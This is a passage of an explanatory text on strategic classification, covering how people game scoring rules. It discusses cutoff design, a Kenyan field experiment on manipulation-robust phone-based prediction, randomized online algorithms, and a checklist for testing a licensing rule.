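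A well-chosen cut can fail when candidates copy people who have already passed. Suppose the cut is 52, but candidates do not know this and try to get within one point of a successful candidate. If they can see somebody who passed with 52, they stop at 51 and are refused. If the only success they can see scored 55, they need 54, which is out of reach for anyone who starts below 52. In both cases the designer has raised the cut by 2 points to guard against gaming that gets nobody in. The best cut therefore depends on which successes people can see. Lv and colleagues simulate the copying while they train the classifier, randomly varying which accepted people each applicant can see.

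The reason given for expecting people to copy is a fairness principle that similar people should receive similar decisions. A sharp cutoff breaks that principle for anyone just below it, so copying to within one point is not safe in this example. People who cannot see the rule might still copy, because they have nothing better to go on.

Limited places also make each worker's best choice depend on what the others do. Suppose the licensing body certifies the top half of applicants, whatever their scores. As under the earlier quota, the cut then settles at 0.97 and 96% of workers train. If the certificate turns out to be worth 2 instead of 4, only 69% train, so the score needed to finish in the top half drops to 0.71. Had the body fixed its cut at 0.97, only 39% of applicants would have passed and 65% would have trained. Ranking corrects part of the body's error about the certificate's value.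 But workers must guess how many others will train before they can tell what score they will need.

### Measuring the response in Kenya

A designer can measure how people respond instead of assuming it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured responses in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners recruited in Nairobi. Lenders in Kenya commonly decide on small loans by analysing how applicants use their phones, and some borrowers have learned to game these systems. The researchers could not make loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid people according to what it inferred about them.

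The researchers first needed to know how hard each behaviour was to change. Every week the app gave each participant a randomly chosen challenge, and some challenges paid for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. In their model, changing a behaviour by *d* units costs ½ × *c* × *d*², so someone who earns β per unit changes it by β/*c*. This let them estimate *c* from the size of the response. For outgoing texts they estimated *c* at about 0.035, which implies that a payment of one US cent per text leads to nearly 30 extra texts a week. For outgoing calls the estimate was 0.48, which implies about two extra calls a week for the same payment per call.

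People also differed in gaming ability. Someone at the 90th percentile found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. As in Frankel and Kartik's model, gaming harms a rule because of these differences.

Björkegren and colleagues used these costs to look for a robust payment formula, meaning the one that would be most accurate after people had responded to it. They compared it with a formula from LASSO, a standard regression method that keeps only the most useful predictors. To pay people for seeming to have a high income, the LASSO formula deducted 0.40 shillings for each text sent and added 0.63 for each call made. The robust formula cut the deduction for texts to 0.11, added a separate deduction of 0.12 for texts sent or received in the evening, and left the payment for calls nearly unchanged.

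In the last stage, participants received messages offering up to 1,000 shillings, about 10 dollars, if the app guessed that they had a certain trait. Some saw only that offer, while others also saw the exact formula and a calculator for trying it out. The table gives the typical error in the weekly payments, in dollars, pooled over all the traits.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected error if nobody responds | 3.66 | 3.74 |
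| Expected error if people see the formula and respond | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Actual error, formula hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Actual error, formula shown | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Showing people the standard formula raised its error by 23%. When people were shown the robust formula instead, its error was 9.3% higher than that of the standard formula when hidden. Switching to the robust formula therefore removed 59% of the error that disclosure added. When people saw the formula, the difference between the two rules was statistically clear for the pooled traits but not for income alone.

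In the second row, the response model predicted that disclosure would more than double the standard rule's error, but the real increase was much smaller. Its prediction was nearly right for the robust rule, which relies less on behaviours that people can easily change. So the robust rule still worked, even though the model used to design it overestimated gaming.

Participants who saw only the offer, such as a reward for looking like a high earner, hardly knew which behaviours to change. Across all the traits, 38.5% of behaviours changed on average in the direction the formula rewarded when the formula was hidden, and 75.4% did when participants could read it.

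Before anyone had a reason to game the rules, phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income and in intelligence, so a flat payment to everyone would have had an error less than 2% above the standard rule's on those two traits. If the other traits were equally hard to predict, a flat payment would have had a lower error than either rule once people could see the rules.

The experiment covers only one kind of response, in which people changed their phone habits but not underlying traits such as wealth or intelligence. Payments rose smoothly instead of depending on a pass mark, and averaged 3 to 4 dollars a week. People could try harder to game a lender's rule when more money is at stake.

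### Cheaper ways to learn the response

Asking people how hard their behaviour is to change would cost less than running an experiment with randomised payments. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) test such a survey in the online appendix to the latest version of their paper. Across the seven behaviours used in the main formulas, the difficulty of change differed by a factor of only about 1.5 according to the survey, but about 100 according to the experiment. The survey still helped with income, where a formula built on its answers had a predicted error of 3.64 dollars, against 3.88 for the standard formula and 3.59 for the one built on the experiment. For intelligence it brought no improvement. All these errors are predictions from the estimated model of behaviour, as the researchers did not try out the survey-based formulas on anyone.

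*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, simulates what happens when the designer is wrong about the costs of changing behaviour. In the simulation, gaming raises the squared error of an ordinary regression from 0.27 to nearly 4,000, while a rule that uses the right costs has an error of 1.9. A rule that doubles the costs and ignores how changing one behaviour makes another easier or harder to change has an error of 10.8. This is far better than the ordinary regression but slightly worse than giving everybody the same average payment, which would have an error of about 10 under the simulation's settings.

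It was a good starting point for refitting, however. Its error fell to 4.4 after one round of refitting to people's responses and to 2.5 after two. Starting from the ordinary regression gave errors of 626 and 8.4. A rough response model can help a designer avoid the worst of the refitting cycles described earlier.

A designer can also learn from people's responses to its rules alone. Björkegren and colleagues mention a 2018 model by Dong and colleagues in which the designer does this without knowing people's aims or costs. The difficulty is again that when someone alters their record, the designer can't see the original, so it can't tell what that person would have done under another rule.

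Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, get around this by having the designer occasionally accept everybody and announce it in advance. Nobody then has a reason to alter their record, so the designer sees the true one and can check every candidate rule against it. The rest of the time, the designer draws a rule at random from those that have made no mistakes so far and reveals it before the person responds.

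Suppose that a share δ of the remaining rules would misjudge the next person. A rule drawn at random then makes a mistake with probability δ, and accepting everybody eliminates that same share of the rules. The two steps complement each other because a random draw works well when δ is small and accepting everybody works well when δ is large. With 1,000 candidate rules, one of them perfect, and 10,000 applicants, the designer would accept everybody about 2.6% of the time, and the guaranteed bound on mistakes would be on the order of 260. When no candidate is perfect, a more elaborate algorithm does almost as well as the best candidate, and Hutton and colleagues prove that its shortfall grows no faster than it would if nobody gamed the rules.

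That guarantee requires the designer to know which records each person could switch to. According to Hutton and colleagues, earlier work shows that without this knowledge the number of mistakes may have to grow in proportion to the number of candidate rules. Their theory also assumes that everyone's true label stays fixed. In the training example, a licensing body that announced guaranteed passes for 2.6% of workers would remove those workers' reason to train, and the overall base rate would fall from 91.1% to 89.2%. In exchange, the body would learn how many people train without an incentive.

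### Checking a rule before announcing it

The licensing body could test its chosen rule in five steps.

1. Recalculate the accuracy and the base rate with the stakes halved and doubled, and with higher and lower costs. If the average cost of training is 0.75 instead of 0.5, for instance, the cut of −0.26 is 79.7% accurate and 80.2% of workers train. A rule that does well only at the central estimate needs better evidence behind it.

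2. Compare the rule with certifying nobody and certifying everybody in each of these cases. With an average cost of 0.75, for instance, refusing everybody beats the cut of −0.26. If a constant rule wins on accuracy but the body would be unhappy to use it, the fault lies in the objective.

3. Measure the base rate before the certificate exists, and again in a pilot in one region. If costs follow a bell curve, these two figures are enough to predict the response to any other cut, and the body does not need to know the stakes and the costs separately. In the training example the first figure is 15.9%. A pilot at −0.26 would bring it to 91% if the certificate is worth 4 and to 57% if it is worth 2. The pilot certificate must be worth as much to workers as the real one, and they need time to respond.

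4. Check training directly, by observing a random sample of applicants at work. The body could instead work backwards from the pass rate, which equals the false positive rate plus the gap times the base rate. But with 400 applicants and a true base rate of 57%, the margin of error would be about 14 points, compared with 5 points for direct observation. Working backwards also fails if some applicants have memorised past papers.

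5. After the launch, keep recording the base rate beside the accuracy, including among applicants who failed. Accuracy can rise while fewer workers train, as it did when the body raised its cut from 2.17 to 3.
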